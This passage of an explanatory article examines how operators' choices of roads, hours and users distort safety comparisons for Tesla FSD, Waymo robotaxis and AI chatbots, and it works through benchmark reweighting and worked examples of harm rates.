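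#### Tesla's case for the comparison

Both groups drive Teslas, so differences between car brands cannot explain the result. Tesla argues that road class is a meaningful proxy for driving complexity because it tracks speed, traffic patterns and the number of intersections. The sample is large, with 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion FSD miles.

Tesla acknowledges that it does not control for traffic density, weather and road surface, time of day, or the complexity of situations such as unprotected turns and construction zones. It says it cannot currently break down its fleet-wide data directly by all of these factors. It describes its results as observational associations, not causal estimates from a randomized experiment. Time of day should be the easiest factor to control for, since Tesla already has collision counts for each day.

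The FSD figures also cover only cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer onboard computer, while the manual group apparently includes older models. Tesla addresses this mismatch in a separate study of lane changes, which includes only Hardware 4 cars whose owners have opted in to FSD. FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes, compared with 528 in 106 million manual ones, a 99% lower rate.

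That figure is hard to accept as it stands, given that the overall reduction in minor highway collisions was 52%. Drivers choose which lane changes to make manually, and they may take over for the difficult ones. A lane change that starts under FSD and goes wrong might also be counted as manual once the driver grabs the wheel. Matching the cars and owners doesn't correct for either problem.

Tesla also tested FSD on fixed routes in six European cities and reports the results by weather and time of day. The system passed more than 99% of over 230,000 tests, such as stopping at a crosswalk, with no safety-critical events. These tests control the conditions, but they measure how FSD handles chosen situations, not how often it crashes in ordinary use.

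### Koopman's objections

In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Koopman criticized Tesla's November 2025 report for claiming that FSD had seven times fewer major collisions. The report's benchmark was cars more than 12 years old on average. Almost any new car is safer than those, so Koopman argues that the right comparison is between Teslas with FSD on and Teslas with it off. On Tesla's own numbers, Teslas with FSD on travel 1.8 times as far between major collisions as Teslas with it off, compared with about six times as far as the older cars. The 2026 dashboard includes Koopman's comparison, but Tesla still describes its oldest cars as the most representative benchmark, and its reductions against them are 71% to 90%.

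Koopman's objection about road classification is harder to answer. The 2025 report divided roads only into highway and non-highway, without clearly defining either. Koopman says some state highways have at least five times the death rate of interstates, so comparing FSD on interstates with manual driving on rural state routes would be grossly unfair. He also notes that Tesla's benchmark has nearly three times as many crashes per mile off highways as on them, while US death rates are almost twice as high on rural roads as on urban ones. This second argument is weaker because it equates rural roads with highways and deaths with airbag crashes.

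The dashboard's four road classes partly address his point, but each class is still broad. Suppose half of manual arterial miles are on roads with five times the crash rate of the other half. If 80% of FSD's arterial miles were on the safer half, FSD would appear to prevent 40% of arterial crashes even if it had no effect. That is too small to explain the 69% reduction on arterials, but it would match the reduction on local roads.

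Koopman's other objections would mostly still apply to the newer data:

- **Easier moments:** FSD reportedly turns off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers, so manual driving gets those miles.
- **Different drivers:** people who pay for FSD may be older, richer or more careful than other Tesla owners, and may live near better roads.
- **Missing crashes:** the most violent crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them. He knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data.
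- **Late handovers:** Tesla's five-second window leaves out crashes that happen longer after the driver takes over.

Violent crashes would destroy the equipment whether or not FSD was on, so the missing crashes bias the comparison between driving with and without FSD only if they are more common in one group. They matter more when Tesla compares its cars with national crash data.

FSD accounts for only about 7% of the miles in the comparison, so drivers could be very selective about using it on easier miles. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving. That conclusion is reasonable for the 2025 report. The later data make it harder to believe that supervised FSD is much more dangerous, because unrecorded conditions would have to produce a large difference within all four road classes, but they don't show how much of the 48%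 comes from the software.

### Whether the result applies in Europe

European regulators also have to decide whether American results apply to their roads. People driving Teslas with active safety features have 38% to 45% fewer major collisions per mile in Europe than in North America, depending on the road class. That difference is about as large as the one between FSD and manual driving in North America, except on arterials. On highways, FSD's rate in North America (0.118 per million miles) is nearly the same as the rate for manual driving in Europe (0.117). Perhaps FSD would also crash less on European roads, but the collision data cannot show whether it would.

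Tesla has little direct evidence from Europe. Its trained engineering drivers covered 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries, with no collisions that Tesla attributes to the system's performance. But over that distance, ordinary owners driving manually would be expected to have only about 0.2 major collisions and 0.7 minor ones, and would have no collision of either kind about 40% of the time.

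Tesla therefore also uses proxies for crashes, such as emergency braking, hard cornering, honking and use of turn signals. Seven traffic-safety researchers criticized this approach in *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Claims Journal. They considered honking and turn signals poor indicators of danger. Hard braking is better, but its relationship to crash rates is not well established. The researchers also objected to comparing professional drivers with ordinary owners, and found no evidence in the study that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

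A fall in honking is especially hard to interpret because only the driver can sound the horn. Someone supervising software may honk less because they are less involved in the driving. In Europe, FSD had far fewer emergency braking activations than manual driving on the three busier classes of road, but slightly more on local access roads, at 683 per million miles compared with 654. The local figure comes from only 37 activations, so the small difference may be due to chance.

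### How regulators have responded

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026, the first approval in Europe (NL Times, *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*, 2026). By October, seven other EU countries had granted national approvals, according to Claims Journal, and regulators elsewhere were relying heavily on the Dutch evaluation.

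It is unclear how much Tesla's crash statistics affected the Dutch decision. 新浪科技's *特斯拉被指夸大FSD安全数据,欧盟审批遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of an earlier Reuters report, quotes RDW as saying that it does not base approvals on marketing claims or outside statistics and does its own road and track testing. RDW did not say whether it had checked Tesla's American figures. Tesla, however, says that it and RDW spent several months auditing its collision data, checking for duplicate events and confirming which control mode each crash belonged to. Such an audit could prevent a repeat of the 2023 revisions, but it could not show whether drivers had used FSD in easier conditions.

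Tesla also made cruder claims to other regulators. It gave Swedish officials a presentation saying that cars with FSD travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver, and that widespread use could save 32,000 lives. Stan (2026), in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, reports researchers' objection that the estimate of lives saved assumes an FSD-equipped Tesla replaces every vehicle on American roads, and that each is at least seven times safer than the one it replaces. The replaced vehicles would include trucks and motorcycles, which have very different crash risks.

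A Swedish investigator told Reuters that his agency looks beyond headline figures and considers all the evidence. An official at Norway's roads authority told Tesla owners lobbying for approval that the company had produced the statistics itself and that they were hard to compare with official crash data, as 新浪科技 also reports. A spokesman for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, suggested that Tesla give its raw data to a university for independent checking.

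*Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister supports fast approval across the EU. Member states may vote on December 15 on the system, which Tesla has renamed "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population.

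## Driverless fleets whose operators choose places and hours

A robotaxi operator decides which streets its cars may use and when. Within those limits, riders decide where the cars drive most of their miles. These choices are easier to adjust for than a Tesla owner's reasons for switching on FSD, because the operator's software drives whole trips and the operator records every mile. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers is still difficult, because nobody tracks where and when ordinary people drive in the same detail.

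### From county averages to the fleet's own streets

Early studies compared self-driving cars with national crash rates. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) lists five from 2015 to 2018 that used all American roads and all types of vehicle. These studies also confused crashes with crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and a robotaxi operator reports every one of its vehicles that crashes. According to Waymo, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. If an analyst compared a fleet's crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look about 70% worse.

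Waymo's researchers later switched to county averages for passenger vehicles on surface streets, meaning all roads except freeways. Waymo used these averages when it opened its public data hub in September 2024. Seven weeks later, it replaced them with benchmarks that gave more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each county where Waymo drives most. In its January release notes, Waymo (2025) reports that the change raised the human benchmark by 18% for crashes in which an airbag deployed, 22% for police-reported crashes and 29% for crashes with an injury.

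The method comes from Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*. They divided San Francisco, Los Angeles and Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix, into map cells of about 1.3 square kilometers. For each cell, they estimated a human crash rate from 2022 police reports and traffic counts. They then averaged those rates, weighting each cell by its share of the 21.9 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2024. If $b_i$ is the human crash rate in cell $i$ and $n_i$ is Waymo's mileage there, the reweighted benchmark is

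$$B_{\text{reweighted}} = \frac{\sum_i n_i b_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

This is indirect standardization, so dividing Waymo's crash rate by this benchmark gives the ratio of observed to expected crashes. As explained earlier, that ratio cannot be used to rank Waymo against another fleet.

In San Francisco, the benchmark for police-reported crashes rose from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. A fleet with 2 such crashes per million miles would be 66% below the first figure and 75% below the second. The ratio of the new benchmark to the old one, which Chen and colleagues call a multiplier, varies by city and by type of crash:

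| Human crashes | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | **1.38** | **1.14** | **1.21** |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

Most of the multipliers are above 1 because riders mainly travel in dense commercial areas, where people crash more often. The two below 1 are for severe crashes in Los Angeles, and neither differs clearly from 1. Perhaps traffic on Waymo's streets there is heavy enough to cause many collisions but too slow to make them severe.

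The cells are still fairly large, and one can contain both a busy main road and quiet side streets. Chen and colleagues could not use smaller cells because police record crash locations imprecisely and the traffic data lack counts for many local roads. They note that large cells tend to pull the multiplier toward 1, so the true effect of location could be bigger.

### What happened as Waymo's service spread

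Chen and colleagues also tracked the San Francisco multiplier over time, which is a good test of whether an operator's cautious start distorts its record. If a company begins on easy streets, the multiplier should start low and rise as the service expands, even if the cars' driving doesn't change.

By January 2023, Waymo had driven 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco, mostly in the Sunset, a southwestern neighborhood where people crash less often than elsewhere in the city, so the multiplier was below 1. Waymo then expanded across the city, reaching the busy northeast last, and soon drove a large share of its miles there. The multiplier rose above 1 and had leveled off by June 2024, when the total reached 5.9 million miles.

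Comparing Waymo with a county average would therefore have overstated its safety at first and understated it later. Suppose a fleet always crashes half as often as people do on the same streets. With a multiplier of 0.9 (an invented value for the early period), it would have 55% fewer crashes than the county average. With a multiplier of 1.38, it would have only 31% fewer. Anyone following those figures would think the cars had become much more dangerous.

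Waymo's cautious start on easy streets mattered little in practice, though. At the county average, human drivers would have had only about 0.6 police-reported crashes in 100,000 miles, far too few to judge a fleet by. Those miles were also less than 2% of Waymo's San Francisco total by June 2024. A cautious start distorts a cumulative record much more if the operator stays on easy streets for millions of miles.

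Waymo's first fleet in the Phoenix area, made up of Chrysler Pacifica minivans, drove 909,000 driverless miles, all in the suburb of Chandler, before Waymo retired it in May 2023. Its multiplier was 1.01, meaning Chandler's streets were about as risky as the county average. The Jaguar I-Pace cars that replaced the minivans cover a wider area, including downtown Phoenix, and their multiplier is 1.14. Human drivers crash about 13% more often on the Jaguars' streets than on the minivans'. Comparing the two fleets' crude crash rates would wrongly attribute that difference to the new cars.

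These multipliers show where people crash more often, which may not be where the software has the most trouble. They also don't explain why Waymo began in the Sunset or in Chandler.

### Adjusting for the hour

Riders also want taxis at different hours from those when most people drive. Chen and colleagues could study this only in San Francisco, where a county agency had estimated traffic by time of day for 2016:

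| Hours | Waymo's miles | All miles in 2016 | Police-reported crash rate (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. to 6 a.m. | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 a.m. to 9 a.m. | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
| 9 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 p.m. to 3 a.m. | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Weighting the last column by Waymo's miles gives the multiplier:

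$$0.056(1.31) + 0.090(0.66) + 0.157(0.96) + 0.292(0.99) + 0.405(1.25) \approx 1.08$$

Weighting the same column by everyone's miles gives 1.00, as it should. Chen and colleagues report 1.07, and rounding in the published table probably explains the difference. The multiplier for airbag crashes is larger, at 1.16.

An increase of 7% or 8% seems small for a fleet that does 40% of its driving between early evening and 3 a.m. One reason is that the last time window lasts eight and a half hours and groups people driving home from dinner with people leaving bars. Wide windows, like large map cells, hide much of the difference in risk.

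The factors of 1.38 for place and 1.07 for time can be multiplied, giving 1.48, only if the hour has the same effect in every neighborhood and Waymo keeps the same hours in each. Neither is likely, since nightlife is concentrated in a few areas.

### Adjusting for place, day and hour together

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, adjusted for place and time together. They combined state crash records for 2023 with detailed traffic volumes from Inrix, a traffic-data company, for the counties containing Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared human drivers' crash rates with Waymo's over 127 million driverless miles through September 2025.

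Between midnight and 4 a.m., human drivers crashed at 2.0 to 4.8 times their average rate on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends, depending on crash severity. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* reports that those hours account for 1.5% of human driving and that the fleet does four times as large a share of its driving overnight. That suggests the fleet drives roughly 6% of its miles overnight.

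If people had driven in the same places and on the same days and hours as Waymo, their crash rates would have been 1.41 to 1.71 times as high as their actual average. The table shows how much lower Waymo's crash rates were than these adjusted human rates. The last column is a new, approximate calculation of the reduction without this adjustment, using both ends of the 1.41 to 1.71 range.

| Crashes | Waymo compared with the adjusted benchmark | 95% interval | Compared with the unadjusted average |
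|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | **82% lower** | 77% to 88% | 69% to 75% lower |
| Airbag deployed | **86% lower** | 80% to 93% | 76% to 80% lower |
| Serious injury or death | **90% lower** | 78% to 100% | 83% to 86% lower |

The reweighting makes Waymo look better, but readers who distrust it can leave it out and still find a large reduction, because most of the reduction doesn't depend on it. In the Autopilot case, by contrast, adjusting for roads removed most of the apparent benefit.

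Waymo estimates that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than people would have had on the same miles, and that 189 of these avoided crashes (53%) were between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Many of the worst human drivers are on the road during those hours, so a service limited to weekday mornings might show a smaller percentage reduction with the same software.

### How the benefit differs between cities

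Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Phoenix accounts for 34% of them, the San Francisco Bay Area for 30%, Los Angeles for 25%, Austin for 8% and Atlanta for 3%. Compared with human-driver benchmarks, which it adjusts for place but not for time of day, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer airbag crashes and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

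The injury results vary a great deal by city:

| City | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower |

Waymo's crash rate is fairly similar everywhere, while the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The percentage reduction therefore depends more on the city's human benchmark than on Waymo's rate.

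Waymo's overall 82% reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on San Francisco. Multiplying each city's benchmark by Waymo's miles there gives about 1,024 expected injury crashes, of which 553 are in San Francisco. That city has 30% of the miles but 54% of the expected crashes. In the other four cities together, Waymo had about 73% fewer injury crashes than expected. The 82% figure fairly describes what the fleet has done so far, but it would change if Waymo shifted its miles from San Francisco to Los Angeles.

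### Separate benchmarks for freeways

Human crash rates on surface streets are the wrong benchmark for freeway driving. Scanlon and colleagues found in their 2025 freeway study that people had 1.7 to 2.8 times as many injury crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways, depending on the city. Freeway rates also varied by city, from 0.7 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 2.4 in Atlanta.

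A growing share of freeway miles could therefore make a fleet look safer than it is. Suppose an operator in Phoenix moves 20% of its driving to freeways. The human benchmark should then fall from 1.95 to 0.8 × 1.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 1.70 injury crashes per million miles, and an analyst who kept using 1.95 would expect about 15% too many human crashes. Waymo says its freeway mileage is still limited. It compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets and plans to report the two kinds of road separately once it has enough miles.

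Showing an improvement in the worst crashes could take a while, because a fleet needs more miles when the human crash rate is lower. A fleet that reduced fatal freeway crashes by 75% would need 0.7 to 1.9 billion freeway miles in a single city to have a good chance of demonstrating it. For police-reported crashes, a 75% reduction would take only 1.8 to 6.5 million miles to demonstrate.

### The insurance institute's comparison

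Teoh and colleagues at the insurance institute found a 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes, which is the main independent check on Waymo's results. Their data on human drivers covered whole urban areas, and they did not adjust it for neighborhood, hour or type of vehicle.

They also pooled all human driving, which weighted each city by its human miles rather than Waymo's. This makes little difference. Applying the human rate for each city and year to Waymo's miles gives about 206 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, or 69% fewer.

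How the urban area is drawn matters much more. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's police-reportable crash rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, where Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes. Their San Francisco area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, although Waymo drove almost entirely within the city. Human drivers in this wider area had 2.55 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, compared with the 5.86 that Chen and colleagues found for San Francisco County in the same year. Comparing Waymo's 1.56 crashes per million miles in the institute's study with the reweighted benchmark of 8.08 would give a reduction of about 81%, though this figure is rough because the two studies use different years and definitions.

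Teoh and colleagues consider the wider area a reasonable comparison because people drive throughout it and its boundaries are easy to define. But using it has the same problem as comparing Danish city doctors with the whole country. For San Francisco, the county figure is probably closer to the right benchmark.

The comparison also depends on uncertain estimates of human mileage. The official estimate for the San Francisco area rose from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, which Teoh and colleagues suspect was a data error or a change in reporting. The higher estimate lowered the calculated human crash rate from 2.72 to 2.03 per million miles. Waymo's 2024 rate of 1.41 is 31% below the 2024 human rate but would be 48% below the 2023 rate.

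In the institute's data, about 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. These are shares of crashes, not miles, so they can't be converted into crash rates. But they suggest that Waymo does more of its driving at night and on slow streets than human drivers do, two differences that could bias the comparison in opposite directions.

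#### Collisions from behind as a rough check

Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars. The second figure is a rough negative control, because the driver behind causes most such crashes. If safer streets explained the whole 40% and reduced every kind of crash equally, Waymo would still have about 47% fewer crashes overall than human drivers. This estimate relies on only 13 collisions, so Waymo's true crash rate could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher than the human rate. The way Waymo's cars brake or stop may also affect how often other drivers hit them.

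### Comparing types of crash

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the mileage problem by comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. It covers 828 driverless crashes from all operators between 2021 and 2024, and uses a language model to sort the written reports into the categories in a national sample of police-reported human crashes. Two types consistently made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes. The share was 23% to 46% as large for crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, and 19% to 56% as large for single-vehicle crashes. The ranges reflect different rules about which crashes were serious enough to count.

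In serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two are equally common. With Waymo excluded, the ratio was about one to seven, but that estimate is very uncertain.

These results are consistent with the lower crash rates but cannot confirm them. A fleet could have a small share of single-vehicle crashes because it rarely has them, or because it has many crashes of other kinds. The language model was wrong about the crash type in about a quarter of the cases that the study could check. Correcting these errors strengthens the result for single-vehicle crashes. The finding on turns is less certain because the federal data provide no direct way to check how well the model identified turns.

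The study's most useful result for harm rates is that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in injury rates between serious driverless and human crashes. About 52% of the driverless cars in the study's crashes had nobody inside. Injuries occurred in 28% of serious driverless crashes and 66% of human ones, but the driverless figure rises to 44% for cars with passengers. Having fewer people in cars benefits public safety, but it doesn't show how well the software drives. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large.

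### Waymo's role in its own evaluation

All the researchers behind the reweighted, hourly and freeway benchmarks work for Waymo, which has an obvious interest in a high human crash rate. This is less worrying because federal rules require the crash reports, which are public, and Waymo publishes its miles for every map cell, so outsiders can recalculate the benchmark. Waymo also credits two outside readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, with prompting some of its October 2024 changes, not all of which helped the company. For example, it began counting injuries of unknown severity, and it reclassified one case, in which a rider fell off a minibike that then tumbled into a Waymo, as an injury crash.

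Waymo still chooses which results to feature. In June 2025 it dropped police-reported crashes from its main page but kept them in the downloadable data. Waymo (2025) explains that California's records miss many crashes that cause only property damage. This is a good reason, since missing human crashes make people look safer than they are. But the dropped measure was also less flattering to Waymo. In its earlier study of 7.1 million miles, its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower than that of human drivers, while its rate of injury crashes was 80% lower.

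Waymo also assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human injury crash rate by about 47%. Without that correction, its current reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction comes from a national estimate and may not suit every city. However, Waymo does not correct airbag crashes for underreporting, and the reduction there is also 82%.

Waymo's crash counts could miss some harm because they include a crash only if something touches its vehicle. Waymo uses this rule because police data also leave out untouched vehicles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 serious crashes reported between August 2025 and March 2026. In one, an SUV entering a freeway tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo would not count this crash if nothing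 touched its vehicle. The rule is fair if human drivers and robotaxis cause such crashes equally often, but nobody knows whether they do.

### Severe weather and newer cars

Waymo's cars stop operating in heavy rain, heavy fog and blowing sand, but the human benchmark includes crashes in those conditions, which makes Waymo look better. Chen and colleagues could not adjust for this because nobody records how many miles people drive in such weather.

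Rain can make only a small difference, though, because only about 5% of human crashes in the institute's data for these cities happened on wet roads. Removing all of those crashes but none of the miles would lower the human crash rate by only about 5%. These cities get little rain and almost no snow, so this result would not extend to Boston or Minneapolis.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and newer cars have better brakes and crash-avoidance features. The best evidence on this comes from studies in which Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims that other people made against the driver or company. They weighted the human rates by the zip codes where Waymo drove. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human drivers. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, it had 86%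 fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

The human groups differ by more than those small changes suggest. On these rounded figures, people in newer cars had about 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. When a system's rate is close to zero, a substantial change in the benchmark barely alters the percentage reduction.

Liability claims also mostly leave out collisions that were clearly someone else's fault. Those collisions make up a large share of Waymo's crashes, so these reductions in claims should be larger than the reductions in crash rates.

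### Which human drivers to compare with

A common objection, summed up in the headline of Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), is that the average driver sets too low a bar because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted driving. Waymo replies that the average driver represents the status quo, so it is the right benchmark for measuring how a new technology changes safety.

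Waymo's advantage would be smaller against careful drivers. Goodall has estimated that "model" drivers, who are sober, rested, attentive and cautious, crash at about two-thirds of the overall rate. Applying that figure to the 2026 study would reduce Waymo's advantage in injury crashes from 82% to about 73%. The true advantage could be even smaller, because impaired drivers cause a larger share of crashes late at night, when Waymo drives more than most people. Waymo uses an attentive, unimpaired driver as a standard in its simulations, but says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

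Robotaxis most directly replace Uber and Lyft drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), by Chen and Shladover, used company reports to compare driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human benchmark, and Cruise's was much higher. Ride-hail drivers are a good active comparator in principle, but Scanlon and colleagues point out in their freeway study that California has no standard rules for what Uber and Lyft must report. Some minor crashes are probably missing, and the data do not give the severity of the rest.

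Crash counts leave out some harms, whichever drivers robotaxis are compared with. Streetsblog USA lists robotaxis that parked in bike lanes, passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles. It also cites a report that Waymos spend almost 15% more time driving around empty than Uber and Lyft cars. This extra driving should have only a small effect on total crashes, however. Waymo says its service would have to increase traffic by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, but the threshold is higher than that. With 80% fewer crashes per mile, a robotaxi would have to drive five times as far as the car it replaced to cause as many crashes.

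### Operators that publish less

Researchers cannot reweight the crash rate of a company that does not publish where it drives. The institute's study includes 41 police-reportable crashes by Cruise's driverless cars and 64 by Waymo's, but Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the other companies publish few or no mileage figures.

Even counting driverless crashes is harder for the other companies. The federal form has a field for who was operating the vehicle. Waymo enters "none" for its driverless cars, while Cruise reported a remote operator. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that selecting only the "none" reports from 2021 to 2024 gives 456 crashes, of which 455 are Waymo's. An analyst who treated these crashes as the record of the driverless industry would be describing Waymo almost entirely.

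Cruise's high crash rate in Chen and Shladover's comparison may also be partly due to the hours it drove, since its 2022 passenger permit covered only 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. In the table from Chen and colleagues, the human rate of police-reported crashes is about 25% to 31% above average in the time windows covering those hours, and the 2026 study suggests a much bigger increase after midnight. Estimating how much of Cruise's excess came from its hours would require its mileage by hour and neighborhood, and Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023.

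## Chatbots and medical AI limited to lower-risk users

A chatbot company usually knows much less about a new user than a robotaxi operator knows about a street, whose crash history the operator can look up before sending a car there. The risk of a conversation depends heavily on whether the person is 14 years old, suicidal or losing touch with reality, but people often keep such things private, and the first sign may come only after many messages.

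Distress in a user's first message is a deployment condition because the chatbot has not yet replied. If distress first appears in the fiftieth message, the chatbot may have partly caused it, as a self-driving car can create a danger just before it hands control back to the driver. By that point the chatbot has been replying, perhaps for weeks, and its replies may have made the person better or worse.

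Unlike streets, people can also react to an operator's rules. A teenager barred from one company's chatbot can lie about their age or switch to a competitor's, where any harm counts toward the competitor's harm rate.

### Age limits and age prediction

If a chatbot company bans children, the conversations of those who leave drop out of the denominator of its harm rate, and any harm they suffer drops out of the numerator. Children who stay by lying about their age remain in both, but the company counts them as adults.

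OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT but separates them from adults. In January 2026 it began using software to estimate which accounts belong to people under 18 (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). Since August it has placed those users, and anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, in a version with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). A harm rate for the adult version therefore excludes these users' conversations and harms, while a rate for ChatGPT as a whole includes them.

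Mistakes in age prediction can distort the rates for both versions. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million teenage users, of whom 50 come to harm each week, and 9 million adult users, of whom 90 do. The company moves 80% of the teenagers and, by mistake, 5% of the adults to a teen version that is no safer than the original.

| | Teenagers | Adults | People harmed per week | Harmed per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
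| One version for everyone | 1 million | 9 million | 140 | **14** |
| Adult version after the split | 0.2 million | 8.55 million | 95.5 | **10.9** |
| Teen version after the split | 0.8 million | 0.45 million | 44.5 | **35.6** |

The number of people harmed is still 140, but both versions look effective. The adult version's rate is 22% below the old overall rate. The teen version's rate is 29% below the 50 per million that teenagers faced before, but only because 36% of its users are misclassified adults.

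Users can also change groups. OpenAI says in its help pages that an updated prediction may move an account to the teen version, and that adults can verify their age to have the protections removed. So a harm that builds up over several weeks might begin in one version and end in the other. Assigning it to the version the person used first, as in the intention-to-treat rule, would at least prevent a late transfer from lowering the adult version's harm count.

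OpenAI has started including tests for under-18s in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The tests use difficult cases on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, so they measure how a model responds to chosen prompts rather than how often teenagers come to harm.

### Sending sensitive conversations to another model

Companies can also send individual conversations, rather than users, to a different model. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had begun re-routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Re-routing moves a conversation from the numerator and denominator of the first model's harm rate to those of the second, but the conversation still counts in the rate for the whole product.

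Suppose a default model handles a million conversations, of which 1,000 are sensitive, and it handles 5% of the sensitive ones badly. Its rate is 50 bad conversations per million. The company then sends 900 of the sensitive conversations to a safer model, which handles 2% of them badly. The default model is left with 5 bad conversations out of 999,100, so its rate falls by 90% even though the model hasn't changed. The safer model has 18 bad conversations out of 900, or 20,000 per million, which makes it look about 4,000 times as dangerous as the default. The real benefit of the routing is the 54% drop in the whole product's rate, from 50 to 23 per million.

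The 100 sensitive conversations that stay with the default model are the ones the router failed to detect, perhaps because the person only hinted at suicide. They are not a random sample either, so the default model could well fail on more than 5% of them.

### How often sensitive conversations go badly

The share of users in distress mostly describes the users. The share of their conversations that a chatbot handles badly is closer to a measure of the system. If $q$ is the share of all conversations that are sensitive, $f$ is the share of those that go badly, and no harm occurs in other conversations, the rate of bad conversations $h$ is

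$$h = q \times f$$

An age limit or an advertising campaign aimed at accountants changes $q$, while retraining the model changes $f$. Reporting $f$ separately keeps a company from getting credit for better replies when it has only switched to less vulnerable users.

But $f$ also depends on the mix of cases, because some sensitive conversations are much harder than others. For example, for its October 2025 update, OpenAI scored the old and new models on difficult test conversations and separately estimated the change in live use. A failure here is a reply that does not fully meet OpenAI's standards.

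| Subject | Failures in tests, old model | Failures in tests, new model | Reduction in tests | Estimated reduction in live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% | 8% | **89%** | **65%** |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | **61%** | **65%** |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 3% | **94%** | **80%** |

For psychosis and emotional reliance, the improvement was clearly larger in the tests than in live use. This is probably partly because the test conversations were deliberately difficult, although differences in grading may also have contributed. The live figures are more relevant to users, but without the original failure rates, a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

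Any estimate of $f$ also depends on which conversations the company's detector flags. False alarms inflate the count of people in distress, which makes the failure rate look too low. If only 100 of 1,100 flagged conversations are truly sensitive and the chatbot handles 10 of those badly, the true failure rate is 10%, but dividing by all 1,100 gives 0.9%. Missed cases may also make the estimate too low, because a chatbot that doesn't recognize a crisis is likely to handle it badly, and a detector similar to the chatbot would leave that failure out of the count.

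Experts disagree about what counts as a failure. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so two companies that both report a 2% failure rate might be using quite different standards.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

A medical company can screen people more thoroughly than a chatbot company because it can ask for identification and health records. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began a pilot in Utah in which AI renews prescriptions. The state's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). To get a renewal from the AI, a patient must pass several checks:

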